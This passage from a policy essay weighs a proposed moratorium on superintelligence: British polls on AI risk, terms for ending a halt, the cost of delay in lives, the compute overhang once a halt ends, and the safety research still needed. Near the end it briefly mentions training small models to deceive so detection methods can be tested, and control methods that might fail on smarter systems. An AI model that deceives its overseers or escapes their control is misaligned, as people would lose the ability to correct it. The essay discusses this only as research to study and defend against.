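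Questions about risk also produce very different results. YouGov polled 1,287 UK adults in December 2025 and found that 75 per cent were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, though only 29 per cent were very concerned. The Office for National Statistics surveyed adults in Great Britain in June 2026 and found that 38 per cent thought AI brought more risks than benefits, 13 per cent thought the reverse and 43 per cent thought them equal (ONS, 2026). A campaigner and a minister could therefore both quote accurate figures while giving different impressions of public opinion, if one cited the 75 per cent who were concerned and the other the 43 per cent who thought the risks and benefits were equal.

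People who publish polls also disagree about what the public wants. Elena Simperl of King's College London concluded from a survey on AI and jobs that the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" (Greenberg, *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI*). She thinks people want AI done better. The Tony Blair Institute, which wants Britain to adopt AI faster, treats public distrust as an obstacle to remove (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025, *What the UK Thinks About AI*), while ControlAI sees similar distrust as a reason to legislate.

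Most of these polls measure whether people want to restrict AI, but the second condition for ending a moratorium requires them to approve of building superintelligence. The closest measure of that approval is the 21 per cent who thought it a good idea, a share that would have to more than double to become a majority. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September after a week of warnings from the industry, suggests that British opinion may be moving the other way.

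A fair test would use a question fixed before the halt began and asked by a body with no stake in the answer. The Office for National Statistics could ask it every six months, and Parliament could vote once a majority had said yes for two years running. One favourable poll would not be enough, since a single accident or medical breakthrough could swing the result. Other countries would need their own tests, and China does not hold free votes. *The perpetual technological cage*, a forum post by one of the Statement's signatories, argues that without a global consensus "the risks will be shared by all, but the upside won't". That is a good reason to ask people in every country, but nobody has a way to do so.

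### Whether the halt would ever end

Some signatories seem unlikely to accept any evidence that superintelligence is safe. The actor Stephen Fry says in Hardin's release that it would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. Someone with that view could never join a consensus that superintelligence was safe. If enough scientists agreed with Fry, the moratorium would in practice be permanent, and its supporters should defend it as a permanent ban.

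Governments could set an expiry date instead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. But if a ban expires unless its members renew it, either superpower can end it by refusing to agree, whereas if it continues until they lift it, either can keep it going by refusing. The Statement's burden of proof requires a ban that continues until lifted, though a nervous government would more readily sign one that expires.

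### What waiting would cost

Lord Patel argued in January that medicine needs AI to develop faster. Supporters of a halt reply that development of narrow AI such as AlphaFold can continue. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who signed the Statement, wants developers to build tools that cure diseases "rapidly". The strength of this reply depends on where the limit is set. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave researchers free to use and improve today's general models. The strict training limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would nearly stop those models from improving, so patients would lose much more than under the narrower ban.

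A rough calculation helps to compare the delay with the danger. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent some share of those deaths from the day it arrived, a halt saves more of the people now alive than it costs when:

*fall in the risk of extinction > years of delay × share of deaths prevented × 0.75%*

If superintelligence would prevent every death, a ten-year halt would have to cut the risk by 7.5 percentage points to offset the deaths during the delay, which is impossible if the risk is only 5 per cent. If it would prevent a tenth of deaths, the halt would need to cut the risk by only 0.75 points. This calculation leaves out money, which counts against waiting, and future generations, who count heavily in favour of it. It also shows that delay has no value by itself, because people would die during a halt whom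 superintelligence could have saved, and no lives would be saved in return if the risk stayed the same.

### The jump when it ends

Chips and ideas could pile up during a halt. Suppose it lasted three years and stopped only the training of larger models. The computing needed for a given ability has been falling about threefold a year, by the estimate in the draft treaty. If the world's stock of AI chips also doubled each year, then:

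*(3 × 2)³ = 216*

On the day the halt ended, a developer could in effect use 216 times as much computing as before it began. Without a halt, the same growth would have come in stages, and testers could have examined each generation of models before the next. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of this problem, since its research continued during the delay.

The figure of 216 is probably too high, because investors would buy fewer chips and fund less research if nobody could train a larger model. Restrictions on research and chip production would reduce it further, but would make the agreement much more intrusive. Members could also raise the limit gradually. If they doubled it every three months, they would need two years to pass 216, which would leave time for tests between increases.

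A sudden collapse of the moratorium is more dangerous than a planned end. If one superpower withdrew after three years, both would probably use everything they had saved up at once, with no timetable. The world could then be worse off than if it had never paused, depending on how much scientists had learned about controlling superintelligence in the meantime.

### The research that would have to continue

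To reach a consensus on control, scientists would need to study existing models closely enough to explain why they act as they do. Clement-Jones told the Lords that, by Amodei's own admission, people understand only 3 per cent of how current systems work. Nobody can measure understanding that precisely, but it is plainly low. Researchers would also have to train small models to deceive, to test whether their methods detect the deception, and let people attack the safeguards. AI would need to do much of the work in some of this research, and ControlAI's draft bill makes no exception for automated safety research. A moratorium that copied the bill would therefore make it harder to reach the consensus on control that is its first condition for ending.

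Money is another constraint. Lloyd told the Lords that a consortium AISI supports was distributing £15 million for alignment research, while the government's sovereign AI unit was investing over £500 million in British start-ups. A moratorium might shift more money to alignment research, because companies could resume building larger models only by showing how to control them. It would also give them a strong motive to produce encouraging results, so other scientists would have to repeat the experiments.

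The hardest problem is that a control method that works on weak models may fail on stronger ones, and finding out requires building them. The agreement could allow this at a few supervised sites, raising the limit one step at a time. Before each step, researchers would publish a prediction of how well their methods would control the next model, and they would continue only if the previous prediction had been right. A long run of correct predictions would be better evidence than anyone has now. But the methods could not be fully tested on a system smarter than the people supervising it until that system had been built, so scientists would have to judge the final step from how weaker systems had behaved.
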